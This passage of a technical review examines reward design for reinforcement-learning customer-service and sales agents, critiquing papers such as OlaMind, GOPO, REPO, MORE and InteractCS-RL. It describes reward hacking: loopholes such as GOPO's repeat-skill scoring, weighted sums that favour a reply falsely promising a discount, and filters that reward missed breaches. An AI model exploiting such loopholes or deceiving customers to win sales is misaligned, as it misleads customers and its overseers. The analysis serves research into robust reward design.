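where $\mathrm{Rep}$ measures repetition and $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures similarity to the scripts. A reply with a repetition score of 0.9 would pass as long as it did not resemble a script, and could even earn the full reward for its length. A word-for-word script would pass if the agent had not used it recently. The stated aim was to discourage both, which would require "and". The mistake may be only in the printed formula, since DuCA's agent did learn to avoid repetition.

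This rule and all the results are the same in the March 2026 preprint and the July ACL conference version. Both versions also give inconsistent settings for the turn advantage. In the main text, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\lambda$ is 0.95, but in the appendix both are 1. With the main-text values, a reply's advantage depends mostly on the next several turns. When both are 1, it depends equally on every later turn, so a good reply can lose credit because of a clumsy one much later.

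### Training on one turn at a time

Switching to the single-turn version had a much larger effect than removing separate normalisation. Its conversion rate was 2.80 points lower than full DuCA's and slightly lower than the SFT model's. It also repeated itself across turns more than the SFT model did (41.75% against 35.87%). Its compliance score rose faster than the others' early in training, which Yang and colleagues attribute to safe but repetitive replies.

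This is good evidence that success on single turns doesn't necessarily carry over to whole calls. A reply can follow company rules and suit the moment but still be useless if the agent said the same thing two turns earlier. An agent that never has to continue its own conversations in training gets little practice at avoiding such repetition.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of turns, however, because the reward also changed. The single-turn version used a weighted sum of compliance and conversion scores for individual turns. Few single replies can close a sale, so the conversion score must have been an estimate of how likely a reply was to lead to one. IterPO's results suggest that a better estimate might have narrowed the gap. IterPO also updates the agent one turn at a time, but its reward is a prediction of how the conversation will end.

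### How realistic were the simulated customers?

All of DuCA's results depend on its user simulator, which Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on 10,000 samples of real conversations. In one of several checks, GPT-4.1 rated how consistently the simulated customers kept to their persona and context. They scored 4.897 out of 5, compared with 4.885 for humans.

Three sales experts also judged 250 excerpts, half with human customers and half with simulated ones. They correctly recognised 36% of the human customers, mistook 52% for simulations and could not decide about the other 12%. The paper presents this as a sign that the simulated customers are realistic, but it doesn't report how the experts classified them. If the experts also labelled about half of the simulated customers as simulations, they could not tell the two groups apart. Labelling most of them as human would instead mean that the experts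 could tell the groups apart quite well but had the labels the wrong way round.

The most relevant check compared simulated conversion rates with those of real outbound calls across 50 combinations of product category and persona, and found a correlation of 0.97. This suggests that the simulator captures which products are easy to sell to which customers. It is weaker evidence that the simulator can rank two agents selling the same product, which training requires. An agent could learn to exploit a weakness that all the simulated customers share, which would raise its conversion rate across all 50 combinations without lowering the correlation.

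## Does combining several scores into one reward solve the problem?

A joint reward combines several scores, such as quality, rule compliance and outcome, into one training signal, so it can cover what a fluency reward leaves out. Training on it usually improves whatever has its own score, but it doesn't guarantee a good agent. Yang and colleagues trained a REINFORCE++ agent with rewards for language, compliance and conversion, and it still converted slightly fewer customers than the SFT model. The result depends a lot on how far the formula lets a good score make up for a bad one. The added scores can also be poor proxies themselves.

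### Adding, multiplying and choosing weights

Most joint rewards are weighted sums:

$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i.$$

When scores are added together, a gain in one can offset a loss in another. Suppose a sales agent can give either of two replies. Reply C wins the sale by promising a discount that doesn't exist. Reply D gives the true price but seldom wins the sale.

| | Fluency | Compliance | Outcome | Sum | Product |
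|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply C | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Reply D | 0.7 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.07 |

With equal weights, the false promise gets the higher total. Raising the weight on compliance above 1.1 reverses the order, and a weight above 2 ensures that no gain in the other two scores can make up for a complete breach. This holds only if the judge detects every breach. If it detects only half of them, the weight has to exceed 4.

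*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) describes two weaknesses of adding scores together. Several slightly good scores can hide one that is critically low, and raising an excellent score adds as much reward as raising an unacceptable one by the same amount. The paper suggests setting a satisfactory level for each score and giving less credit for improvements above it. A service agent that is already polite enough would then gain little reward from becoming more polite.

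Training on a sum also favours whichever scores are easiest to improve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a tool-using agent on a sum of five scores, one for correct answers and four for good working habits, such as avoiding redundant steps. The agent behaved better than one trained on correctness alone. But points for good habits are often easier to earn than the point for a correct answer, so the total can rise while correctness falls.

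Giving a neglected score more weight doesn't always help. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on models that turn text into diagrams of business processes. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the unweighted reward beat all three weighted versions on every measure of quality, including the one each version emphasised. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, every weighted version made the diagrams easier to understand but worsened their syntax, regardless of which quality had extra weight. The task was not dialogue, but the results are a reason to measure the effect of changing a weight.

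Multiplying scores prevents a high score from making up for a zero, so reply C earns nothing. But a high score can still offset a smaller fault. If compliance falls from 1 to 0.9, an 11% rise in fluency restores the product. Multiplication also makes rare outcomes harder to learn from. If the outcome score is 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise, every conversation without a sale earns 0, however well the agent behaved. At the matchmaking platform's conversion rate, 98% of groups of four would then provide no training signal, not even about compliance. If scores can be negative, the product of two negative scores is a positive reward.

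*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) takes a middle course, with a reward meant to represent the chance that a reply is good in every respect. Let $\sigma(r_i) = 1/(1+e^{-r_i})$ turn each raw score into the chance that the reply is good on that property. If the properties are independent, the chance that it is good on all of them is the product of these values, and its logarithm is

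$$\sum_i \log \sigma(r_i).$$

A reply with raw scores of 1 and 1 has the same plain sum as one with scores of 4 and −2, but the chance of being good on both measures is 53% for the first reply and 12% for the second. Raising an already high score hardly changes the transformed sum, while raising a very low one changes it a lot. Even so, no score acts as a hard limit, unlike the budgets and gates that some developers use for company rules.

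Rewarding only rule compliance can also do harm. *R^3* (2026) trained a model to rewrite advertisements that broke a platform's rules. When compliance was the only reward, the model made the advertisements compliant but changed them far too much. Adding a reward for minimal edits reduced this problem, and adding one for coherence preserved the language and meaning. In a three-day live test, the final model's compliance rate was 2.62% higher than an SFT model's, and advertisers adopted its rewrites 21% more often.

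### A weighted sum in customer service

The most detailed test of a weighted sum in customer service comes from the Chinese technology company ByteDance. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* introduces a benchmark, OlaBench, and a training method, OlaMind. OlaBench grades dialogue quality, compliance and tool use from 1 to 5. It also measures how often replies create a critical business risk, such as by promising more than the platform can guarantee, and how often they contain hallucinations (made-up or mistaken information).

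OlaMind uses two rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO, each after supervised fine-tuning. The first round rewards quality, compliance and tool use, and adds a score based on criteria written for each case. The second also penalises risk, hallucination, prohibited terms and excessive length. Most rewards have a weight of 1, but hallucination has a weight of 3. A hallucination therefore lowers the total reward as much as falling from the best to the worst score on quality, compliance and tool use together. A critical risk lowers it only as much as the same fall in quality alone.

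The results below are for the strongest of the three models that the researchers trained.

| Stage | Quality | Compliance | Tool use | Business risk | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuning | 3.81 | 3.43 | 3.28 | 11.1% | 43.9% |
| First reinforcement learning | 4.25 | 4.15 | 4.10 | 13.6% | 38.1% |
| Second fine-tuning | 3.85 | 3.82 | 3.65 | 16.6% | 38.6% |
| Second reinforcement learning | 4.03 | 4.19 | 4.11 | 8.7% | 19.7% |

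All the rewarded scores rose in the first round. Of the two unrewarded measures, risk rose slightly and hallucination fell. The same happened in the other two models, although the increases in risk were small enough to be due to chance. The paper attributes the high hallucination rate after this round to too much exploration, but the rate was even higher before the round. The first fine-tuning had raised it from an original 23.7%.

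The researchers then retrained the final model several times, leaving out one reward each time. The table shows the effect on the measure that the missing reward was meant to improve.

| Reward left out | Its measure with all rewards | Without that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue quality | 4.03 | 3.93 |
| Compliance | 4.19 | 4.11 |
| Tool use | 4.11 | 3.93 |
| Business risk | 8.7% | 16.2% |
| Hallucination | 19.7% | 32.7% |

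(The paper's text gives 27.7% for the last figure, but its table gives 32.7%.) Without the hallucination reward, dialogue quality rose slightly, from 4.03 to 4.07, while made-up information became much more common. This is good evidence that omitting a reward matters, because OlaBench has 1,000 test cases each for risk and hallucination, and differences this large are unlikely to come from the choice of cases. However, each version seems to have been trained only once.

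Leaving out the compliance reward had little effect, probably because the case-specific criteria also covered the company's rules. A language model writes 8 to 16 of these criteria for each case, with weights from 1 to 5 for good behaviour and −1 or −2 for faults. In one example, a customer wants a suspended account restored, and the agent may only ask which penalty record the question concerns. Suitable use of emojis has a weight of 3, while breaking the list of prohibited actions has a weight of −2. The judge treats the weights as a guide to importance and gives one overall mark from 1 to 5. If it added them instead, a suitable emoji could make up for a prohibited action, although an agent that broke the prohibition would probably also fail the criterion for sticking to its task, which has a weight of 5. The overall mark still depends on how far the judge lets friendliness offset a violation.

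The final OlaMind model scored 83.64 overall on OlaBench, compared with 70.58 for GPT-5.2. This comparison favours OlaMind because it trained on rewards that closely follow the benchmark's grading, which GPT-5.2 did not.

The live tests are more convincing. ByteDance randomly assigned users to OlaMind or the existing production system, which also used a language model. The main measures were the share of sessions users marked as resolved and the share that went to human staff.

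| Setting and model | Sessions | Resolution | Transfer to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community support, first fine-tuning | 5,000 | +11.79% | −2.55% |
| Community support, final model | 14,100 | +28.92% | −6.08% |
| Livestream support, first fine-tuning | 17,600 | +8.10% | −1.88% |
| Livestream support, final model | 8,800 | +18.42% | −7.12% |

The fine-tuned model already beat the production system, so reinforcement learning can't explain all of OlaMind's advantage. The final model's larger gains suggest that the later stages helped, although the two models were not compared directly and the later stages included more fine-tuning. In daily checks after launch, annotators found critical risks in fewer than 0.05% of the final model's conversations. The rate was much higher on OlaBench because it focuses on difficult cases. A weighted sum can therefore accompany better results for customers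 and few serious breaches, at least when the scores cover the main risks and people keep checking them.

### How GOPO rewards a plan

GOPO, the training method from Xu and colleagues, divides the work between two models. The Expert Agent reads the recent conversation, along with labels for the customer's intent and emotion, and chooses a sequence of up to five skills from a fixed list. The Customer Service Agent writes a reply that uses those skills. This split is meant to let the Expert Agent learn what moves a conversation forward without also having to learn how to phrase replies.

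The planner's reward compares its sequence with a reference plan that a "Teacher" produced in advance. In a reference plan $T$ with $n$ skills, the first skill has relevance $n$, the next $n-1$, and so on down to 1. Any skill outside the plan has relevance 0. The reward for a chosen plan $P$ of $m$ skills is

$$R^E = \frac{\mathrm{DCG}(P)}{\mathrm{DCG}(T)}, \qquad \mathrm{DCG}(P) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{2^{\mathrm{Rel}(p_i)} - 1}{\log_2(i+1)}.$$

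DCG, or discounted cumulative gain, is a common measure of search results. It gives more credit for relevant items and for placing them early.

Suppose the reference plan is to calm the customer, check the order and then state the refund rule. These skills are worth 7, 3 and 1 points, and the formula divides the points for the first, second and third skills in a plan by 1, 1.58 and 2. The reference plan therefore gets $7 + 1.89 + 0.5 = 9.39$ points, which corresponds to a reward of 1.

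| Chosen plan | Reward |
|---|---|
| Calm, check, state the rule | 1.00 |
| Calm, check | 0.95 |
| Check, calm, state the rule | 0.84 |
| Calm | 0.75 |
| Check, state the rule | 0.39 |
| Calm, calm, calm | 1.59 |

Leaving out the refund rule lowers the reward by only 5%, because the formula gives later skills less weight. In a five-skill plan, leaving out the last skill lowers it by less than 1%. This weighting is a poor fit for an SOP, where the last step may be a compulsory disclaimer. Adding unnecessary skills after the correct ones does not lower the reward.

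The formula as printed has a loophole. Repeating the first skill scores 1.59 because each repeat earns the full relevance again, and five repeats would score 2.20. Xu and colleagues limit the length of a plan but state no rule against repeats. Their code may have removed duplicates, and the planner's good results suggest that it did not learn to keep repeating one skill. Anyone who implements the reward from the paper should still count each skill only once.

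### Where is the business result?

The reply writer has a separate reward, in which GPT-4 scores each reply on several dimensions of quality, compliance and diversity:

$$R^A = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \alpha_k S_k,$$

where $S_k$ is the score on one dimension and $\alpha_k$ is its weight.

The writer's training loss also has a term for how far the reply's meaning is from the chosen skills. This term makes following the plan one more goal to balance against the others, although Xu and colleagues call the plan a "hard constraint".

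The joint reward at turn $t$ is

$$R_t = w_t^E R_t^E + w_t^A R_t^A,$$

where the planner's weight $w_t^E$ grows as the conversation continues. Early on, a polished reply can make up for a poor plan more easily than it can later. Xu and colleagues describe the joint reward as going to both models, but the printed loss for the writer contains only $R^A$.

They also describe the reward as "directly tied to business metrics", but neither part of it includes a recorded sale, a resolved case or any other business outcome. An agent that matched the teacher's plan and received top scores from GPT-4 would earn the maximum reward even if the customer bought nothing. If the teacher had learned from successful conversations, its plans could contain some indirect information about sales, but the reward would still measure agreement with the teacher.

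### GOPO's results

GOPO's main test measure gives credit for completing three tasks (matching the customer's requirements, providing information and guiding the conversation) and gives less when they take more turns. It doesn't record sales either. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GOPO scored 0.6% to 7.7% higher than PPO across all four datasets. Its gain over Memento, another training method, was 9% to 12% according to the paper's text, but 4.7% to 10.3% according to its results table.

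Xu and colleagues don't state what reward the PPO model received. If it was a general preference score, GOPO's lead could come from the joint reward, the separate planner or both. They removed the planner in a further test, using a 14-billion-parameter model on two datasets.

| Version | Mgshop: task completion | Mgshop: BLEU | TmallBrand-A: task completion | TmallBrand-A: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
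| GOPO | 0.948 | 0.279 | 0.851 | 0.186 |
| GOPO without planner | 0.937 | 0.217 | 0.802 | 0.227 |
| Untrained, with planner | 0.735 | 0.251 | 0.637 | 0.213 |
| Untrained, without planner | 0.433 | 0.240 | 0.182 | 0.182 |

On TmallBrand-A, removing the planner from the trained system raised BLEU, a word-overlap score, but lowered task completion by 5.7%. Xu and colleagues present this as evidence that BLEU is a superficial measure. On Mgshop, removing the planner lowered both scores. The TmallBrand-A result shows that a text score can rise while task success falls, but it doesn't establish a general pattern.

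The planner made a very large difference to the untrained models but a small one after training, especially on Mgshop. The writer seems to learn during training much of what the planner would otherwise provide. The test removes the planner and its reward together, so it can't show how much the reward contributed.

A bad planner can be worse than none. On Mgshop, GOPO's trained writer scored 0.937 on task completion without a plan, but only 0.738 with plans from Gemini 2.5. On TmallBrand-A, Gemini's plans were slightly better than no plan. Replacing the writer mattered less. With GOPO's planner, DeepSeek-R1's replies scored within 0.003 of the trained writer's on both datasets.

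GOPO at least measured task completion. *PersuaRL* (2026), a method for selling insurance, combines five rewards, including ones for engagement, customer intent and avoiding repetition. Its test of the combination measured text overlap, similarity of meaning and word variety. Using all five rewards scored best, but these measures can't show whether the agent persuaded anyone to buy insurance.

### REPO: scaling a preference score

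The hotel negotiation agent in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* learned from a reward that multiplies scores. Researchers at Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform, call the method Reward-Enhanced Policy Optimization (REPO). It has three sources of reward:

- a reward model trained on 6,632 preference samples from language experts and human negotiators
- an LLM judge that deducts points for faults such as ignoring an angry hotel manager or accepting too high a price
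- simple programmed rules that detect faults such as mixed languages, repeated phrases and internal terms

REPO adds the judge's and the rules' scores and limits the total $E$ to between −100 and 100. This total then scales the reward model's score $R_{\mathrm{model}}$:

$$R_{\mathrm{total}} = R_{\mathrm{model}}\left(1 \pm \frac{E}{100}\right).$$

The sign is plus when the reward model's score is positive and minus when it is negative, so a good $E$ always raises the reward. The first version of *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, from October 2025, printed only a plus sign. Taken literally, that formula would have penalized a reply with a negative score more heavily for following the rules.

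The corrected formula can scale a positive score anywhere from zero to double its value, but it can't turn a positive score negative or a negative score positive. A reply that the reward model scores positively will therefore never rank below one it scores negatively, however many rules the first breaks and the second follows.

When reward-model scores are positive, a reply that breaks a rule can still get a higher total than one that complies. Suppose one reply accepts a price above the company's limit, a 20-point deduction, and has a reward-model score of 3. Its total is $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$, while a compliant reply with a score of 2 gets only 2. In general, a reply with a 20-point breach gets the higher total if its reward-model score is more than 1.25 times that of a compliant reply. Wrongly assuming that a silent hotel has agreed is a 30-point deduction, and the threshold is then about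 1.43. Rule-based deductions could raise these thresholds, but the paper doesn't report their sizes.

A reward of zero can still discourage a reply, because training uses the advantage, which is the reward minus the value function's prediction. If the predicted reward is 2, a reply that earns 0 has a negative advantage and becomes less likely. A reward of zero would encourage a reply only when the predicted reward is negative.

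Another problem is that, under the printed instructions, the judge stops penalising breaches in a conversation after the first one. It checks the earlier turns first, and if it finds a fault there, it gives the new reply a score of 0, meaning no deduction. This avoids penalising a new reply for an old mistake, but it leaves only the programmed rules to catch further breaches. The paper prints a simplified version of the instructions, so the real system may handle this differently.

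REPO lets developers respond to new faults without collecting more preference data. For example, when the agent negotiated over only one room in calls about several, the team could add that case to the judge's instructions, and when it used the word "work-order", they could add a rule against it. Like the penalties in Dynalize, these corrections come only after someone notices the problem.

### Did the combined reward cause REPO's gains?

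Three experts (a negotiator, a linguist and a computer scientist) assessed the trained models on 30 ordinary conversations and 45 difficult ones where an earlier model had made mistakes. They rated the ordinary conversations from 1 to 5. In the difficult ones, a "fix" could still have minor or major problems, while a "clean fix" had none.

| Model | Average rating | Conversations with an excellent reply | Difficult cases fixed | Fixed cleanly |
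|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.43 | 13.3% | – | – |
| SFT | – | – | 93.3% | 31.1% |
| DPO | 3.80 | 33.3% | 93.3% | 40.0% |
| PPO | 3.33 | 10.0% | 86.7% | 33.3% |
| GRPO | 4.30 | 43.3% | 71.1% | 44.4% |
| REPO | 4.63 | 66.7% | 93.3% | 75.6% |

GRPO comes close to the failure this report describes. Its ordinary conversations were rated much higher than those of DPO, which trains directly on preferences without a separate reward model. But GRPO left 13 of the 45 difficult cases unfixed, compared with 3 for DPO and SFT, although its fixes were more often clean. Better average quality can therefore hide failures in the cases a company worries about most.

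REPO had both high ratings and few unfixed cases. Its clearest advantage over GRPO is in clean fixes, with 34 of 45 against 20. Its lead in excellent replies is only 20 conversations to 13 and could be due to chance.

Whether the combined reward explains these results depends on which reward the other methods used. The 2026 version attributes REPO's gains to "reward design" because all the reinforcement learning methods had the same training settings and budget. Neither version states directly which reward PPO and GRPO used. The 2025 version criticises both as vulnerable to reward hacking when they rely on "single-source signals", which suggests they used the reward model alone.

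If so, the comparison with PPO is the most informative, since REPO also uses a value function and computes advantages in much the same way. But PPO did slightly worse than the original model, while GRPO, presumably with the same reward, did much better. Without a combined reward, GRPO closed about three quarters of the gap in average rating between PPO and REPO. PPO's poor result may therefore be due more to how its training went than to its reward. GRPO was itself handicapped by comparing only three attempts at a time. A version of REPO without the judge or without the rules would have given a clearer answer, but the researchers didn't report one.

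They also tested REPO in 9,653 real conversations with hotels. The share of hotels that responded after the agent's opening line rose from 46.72% to 58.86%, and the share of price requests that ended in agreement rose from 19.32% to 25.26%, about the rate human negotiators achieve. Both increases are far too large to be due to chance.

The live test compared the new agent with an older system that chose its replies by classifying the hotel's intent. It excluded the SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO models because they did not meet the company's requirements for stability and compliance. The test is strong evidence that the new agent was better than the old system, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from combining rewards or how often the agent broke company rules in the live calls.

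### When rewards pull in different directions

Adding a reward can make training worse even when the reward is accurate. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Multiple Goals*, studied ByteDance agents that sell loans and answer customers' questions, which requires them to state facts such as interest rates and credit limits correctly and sound natural. Training on the sum of a reasoning reward and a reply-quality reward gave worse results for both reasoning and reply quality than training on each reward separately. The scores also fluctuated more during training, with the standard deviation of reasoning accuracy rising from 0.030 to 0.073.

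The MORE method trains the model for the two goals separately. At each step, it first trains the model to recall customer details and calculate interest, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It then trains the model to write better replies, using a frozen copy from the first stage as the reference for the KL penalty. The penalty is meant to preserve the reasoning ability without adding the reasoning reward to the others.

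The reply reward is a weighted sum of scores for naturalness, consistency with the customer's details, faithfulness to the conversation and other qualities. Its weights change during training. MORE estimates how strongly each score would change the model (the size of its gradient), ranks the scores from strongest to weakest and gives them the weights

$$\lambda_j = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{rank}(j) - 1}{n}.$$

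With five scores, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Using ranks prevents one extremely large gradient from completely dominating the update, but the score with the largest gradient still gets the most weight. If fluency varies a lot among the attempts and compliance hardly varies, fluency gets the larger weight. This is nearly the opposite of separate normalisation, which reduces the influence of scores that vary more. Adaptive weights can therefore reflect what is easy to change at the moment instead of what the company values.

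Adaptive weights seem to have helped in this case. An LLM judge scored versions of the loan-selling agent that each lacked one part of the method.

| Version | Naturalness | Reasoning | Faithfulness | Coverage of customer's needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORE | 1.65 | 1.55 | 1.28 | 1.57 |
| Without adaptive weights | 0.97 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.48 |
| Reasoning and replies trained together | 1.22 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.56 |
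| Without reasoning practice | 1.43 | 1.27 | 1.20 | 1.53 |

Naturalness fell most in the version without adaptive weights. Li and colleagues write that reasoning also fell most in this version, but the table shows larger drops in the other two. Training both goals together gave better reasoning than leaving out the practice, but worse naturalness and faithfulness. So the goals did conflict, though the model still learned something about reasoning from the mixed reward. The judge used the same kinds of scores as the training reward, which probably favoured the full method, but its ratings agreed fairly well with human annotators' ratings (rank correlation 0.77).

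In a 14-day live test against an older system that followed prepared scripts, MORE raised loan-campaign conversions by 16.53% overall and by 30.09% among customers who answered the call. In customer service, where the older system retrieved answers from a list of common questions, satisfaction rose by 1.12% and transfers to human staff fell by 1.83%. None of MORE's rewards measured conversion, so better factual accuracy and more natural language may have been enough to improve sales over a script. The test can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of replacing a script with a language model.

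Li and colleagues also compared MORE with human callers and with customers who received no call. MORE's conversion rate was about 89% of the human callers' rate, but its increase over making no call was only about 60% of theirs. These figures imply that customers who received no call converted at roughly 70% of the human callers' rate. Most of the recorded conversions would therefore have happened anyway, and a reward for every conversion would have credited the agent for them.

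## Can company rules be enforced as constraints?

A joint reward puts every score on one scale, so a ban on promising refunds can be traded against a warmer tone or an extra sale. A company that sets such a ban usually doesn't want that trade-off. For stricter enforcement, developers can subtract a penalty for each breach, withhold reward from replies that break a rule, or block those replies before customers see them. They can also limit how often the agent may take a given action, and adjust the penalty until the agent stays within the limit.

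### Penalties, gates and filters

A penalty subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the reward for each breach. Breaking the rule still raises the total reward whenever it adds more than $\lambda$ to the other scores. For the sales agent that invents a discount, the penalty would have to exceed 1.1.

A gate multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on compliance. If $r$ is the reward for everything else and $g$ is a compliance score from 0 to 1, one form is

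$$R = r\,\bigl(f + (1-f)\,g\bigr),$$

where $f$ is a floor. With $f = 0$, a reply with a compliance score of 0 earns nothing. With $f = 0.4$, it keeps 40% of its reward, and it outranks a fully compliant reply if its $r$ is more than 2.5 times as high.

Penalties and gates work only through training, so the trained model can still write a forbidden reply, whereas a filter acts on the reply itself. *Optimizing Conversational Product Recommendation via Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2025) proposes a compliance layer that checks each action of a sales agent before the agent carries it out. If an action fails, the agent sends a fallback reply, or training treats the action as unavailable. Liu expects this to let agents explore safely but reports no experiments.

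Filtering is simple when the agent picks from a fixed list of messages. When it writes its own text, the filter has to judge every reply, and it will block some acceptable replies and miss some breaches. If it wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable replies, about 10% of conversations with ten replies will contain at least one needless interruption. If the filter runs during training, the breaches it catches receive no reward but the ones it misses receive their full reward, so training can favour the breaches it misses.

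### Budgets and bans

A constraint with a limit has the form

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \delta,$$

where $J_R$ is the policy's average reward per conversation, $J_C$ is its average cost and $\delta$ is the limit. Gao and colleagues set up customer service this way in InteractCS-RL, their training method for agents that handle food-delivery complaints. The cost is the share of conversations in which the agent issues a voucher, and the limit is 30%.

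Such a limit suits a budget, because the company cares about the total and can let the agent decide which customers to compensate. But the limit doesn't control individual decisions. An agent that gives vouchers to 30 customers in 100 meets the limit even if none of the 30 had a valid complaint.

A rule such as "verify the customer's identity" has to hold in every conversation. In theory, a developer can ban breaches by setting the limit to $\delta = 0$, but training can respond only to breaches that occur in its samples. If an agent breaks a rule once in 1,000 conversations, a batch of 128 conversations will contain no breach 88% of the time.

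### Food-delivery complaints with a voucher limit

The complaints in InteractCS-RL are about late, damaged, cold or missing food. The agent can talk to the customer and issue at most one voucher per conversation. It can't refund money or send a new meal, and its instructions forbid it to promise things it can't do.

The simulated customers draw on 43 profiles that a language model extracted from real conversations. A profile describes how the person talks, how readily they give information, how they deal with conflict and how easily they get upset. Each customer also has one of four kinds of demand, such as insisting on a full refund or only wanting the company to acknowledge the problem. The agent sees neither the profile nor the demand.

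The reward for turn $t$ is

$$R_t = S + Q_t - \lambda V_t.$$

$S$ is the simulated customer's final satisfaction score, $Q_t$ is the judge's score for the turn, and $V_t$ is 1 if the agent issues a voucher then and 0 otherwise. The judge considers whether the reply suits the customer and the stage of the conversation, whether it is concise and truthful, and whether it follows the rules for complaints. Under one of those rules, the judge should lower the score if the agent issues a voucher before it has enough information. Training uses GRPO with four conversations per customer.

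### How a limit becomes a price

The multiplier $\lambda$ comes from a standard way of handling constraints, the Lagrangian. It moves the limit into the objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - \delta\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Training adjusts the policy to maximize $\mathcal{L}$ and $\lambda$ to minimize it. If the agent issues too many vouchers, the bracket is positive and a larger $\lambda$ lowers $\mathcal{L}$, so the penalty rises. The bracket is negative when the agent stays below the limit, and the penalty then falls towards zero.

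For any given $\lambda$, the term $\lambda\delta$ doesn't depend on the policy, so the agent maximises $J_R - \lambda J_C$, which is the reward minus a penalty. The only difference from a fixed penalty is that training sets the weight $\lambda$.

Suppose a voucher would add between 0 and 1 to the reward, with customers spread evenly over that range. The agent does best by issuing a voucher whenever the gain exceeds the penalty $\lambda$, so it compensates a share $1 - \lambda$ of customers. Limiting vouchers to 30% of customers therefore requires a penalty of 0.7, and limiting them to 20% requires 0.8. The vouchers go to the customers whose satisfaction they improve most, which is a sensible way to spend a budget. This approach would be wrong for identity checks, because the agent would learn to skip them for the customers who found them most annoying.

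The simplest way to find $\lambda$ is to raise it a little after each step in which the agent exceeds the limit, and lower it otherwise. Gao and colleagues say that this tends to overshoot and oscillate. They use a PID controller, a device from engineering that adjusts a setting according to the size, history and direction of an error. If $e$ is the current error (the voucher rate minus the limit), $e'$ is the error one step earlier and $E$ is the sum of all errors so far, the new penalty is

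$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + K_P\,e + K_I\,E + K_D\,(e - e').$$

The gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set how strongly the penalty responds to each of the three. The penalty stays between 0 and a maximum, which Gao and colleagues set at 5.

Take invented gains of $K_P = 2$, $K_I = 0.5$ and $K_D = 1$, and a current penalty of 0.5. The voucher rate has just risen from 36% to 40%, so the error is 0.10 and has grown by 0.04. Suppose the errors so far add up to 0.20. The new penalty is

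$$0.5 + 2(0.10) + 0.5(0.20) + 1(0.04) = 0.84.$$

A voucher now has to add 0.84 to the rest of the reward to be worth giving. If the rate then drops to 28%, the same formula lowers the penalty only slightly, to 0.77, because the sum still includes the earlier overspending.

### What each part of the reward did

Gao and colleagues trained versions of their 7-billion-parameter agent without parts of the reward and tested them on the harder of two groups of simulated customers.

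| Version | Satisfaction (1–5) | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 2.00 | 41.7% |
| Turn quality only | 2.42 | 41.2% |
| No cost term | 2.60 | 38.8% |
| Fixed penalty | 2.52 | 24.6% |
| Full method | 2.74 | 30.8% |

The version trained on turn quality alone is the most informative. A judge scored its logic, which covers reasoning and adherence to procedure, at 10.21 out of 12, compared with 10.07 for the full method and 9.64 for the SFT model. Its lead over the full method is well within the variation between test runs. But this version had less satisfied customers than the full method and issued far more vouchers.

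This agent's logic was better than the SFT model's, but its voucher rate was almost the same. This is a mild form of proxy-reward failure, though satisfaction did rise. It occurred even though the training judge was told to mark down premature vouchers. A judge that evaluates one reply at a time can rate every voucher as justified and still be unable to detect that the agent is giving out too many. When the turn-quality score was left out instead, logic dropped to 9.56.

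Removing only the cost term left the voucher rate at 38.8%. Gao and colleagues explain this as the agent using compensation to buy satisfaction, but its customers were less satisfied than those of the agent with a limit. A limit can't raise the highest total reward an agent could achieve. It might have pushed the constrained agent to learn better ways of calming people, or the 0.14 difference in satisfaction may be due to chance.

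The fixed penalty kept vouchers well below the limit but somewhat reduced satisfaction. The chosen value was too high, and a lower one might have brought them close to 30%. Finding that value could take several training runs, and the adaptive penalty avoids that search. An adaptive penalty without the PID controller ended at 34.5%.

These comparisons are imprecise because each rate comes from 80 simulated customers tested three times, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points. The difference between the adaptive penalties with and without the controller is about nine conversations out of 240. Two training runs with different limits provide better evidence for the controller. The voucher rate settled at about 28% with a limit of 30%, and at about 20% with a limit of 20%. In the second run, the agent began issuing more vouchers again around step 60, and the penalty rose sharply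 until the rate came back down.

### Which agents met the limit

| Agent | Satisfaction, harder customers | Vouchers, harder customers | Satisfaction, easier customers | Vouchers, easier customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.91 | 70.0% | 2.12 | 70.4% |
| LongCat-Flash | 2.18 | 93.3% | 2.32 | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 1.88 | 37.9% | 2.09 | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SFT | 2.15 | 45.0% | 2.13 | 44.6% |
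| Qwen2.5-7B, InteractCS-RL | 2.74 | 30.8% | 2.82 | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, InteractCS-RL | 3.05 | 27.5% | 3.21 | 28.7% |

Only the 14-billion-parameter agent trained with InteractCS-RL stayed under the 30% limit with both customer groups. The 7-billion-parameter agent slightly exceeded the limit with the harder customers and exceeded it by more with the easier ones. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model met the limit with the easier group.

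Gao and colleagues describe the large general-purpose models as severely over budget, but the printed instructions don't mention the 30% limit. In them, the agent is told to balance satisfaction with cost control and that compensation is never mandatory. The comparison would have been fairer if every model had been given the limit, although a model that handles one conversation at a time would still have no record of how many vouchers it had given to other people.

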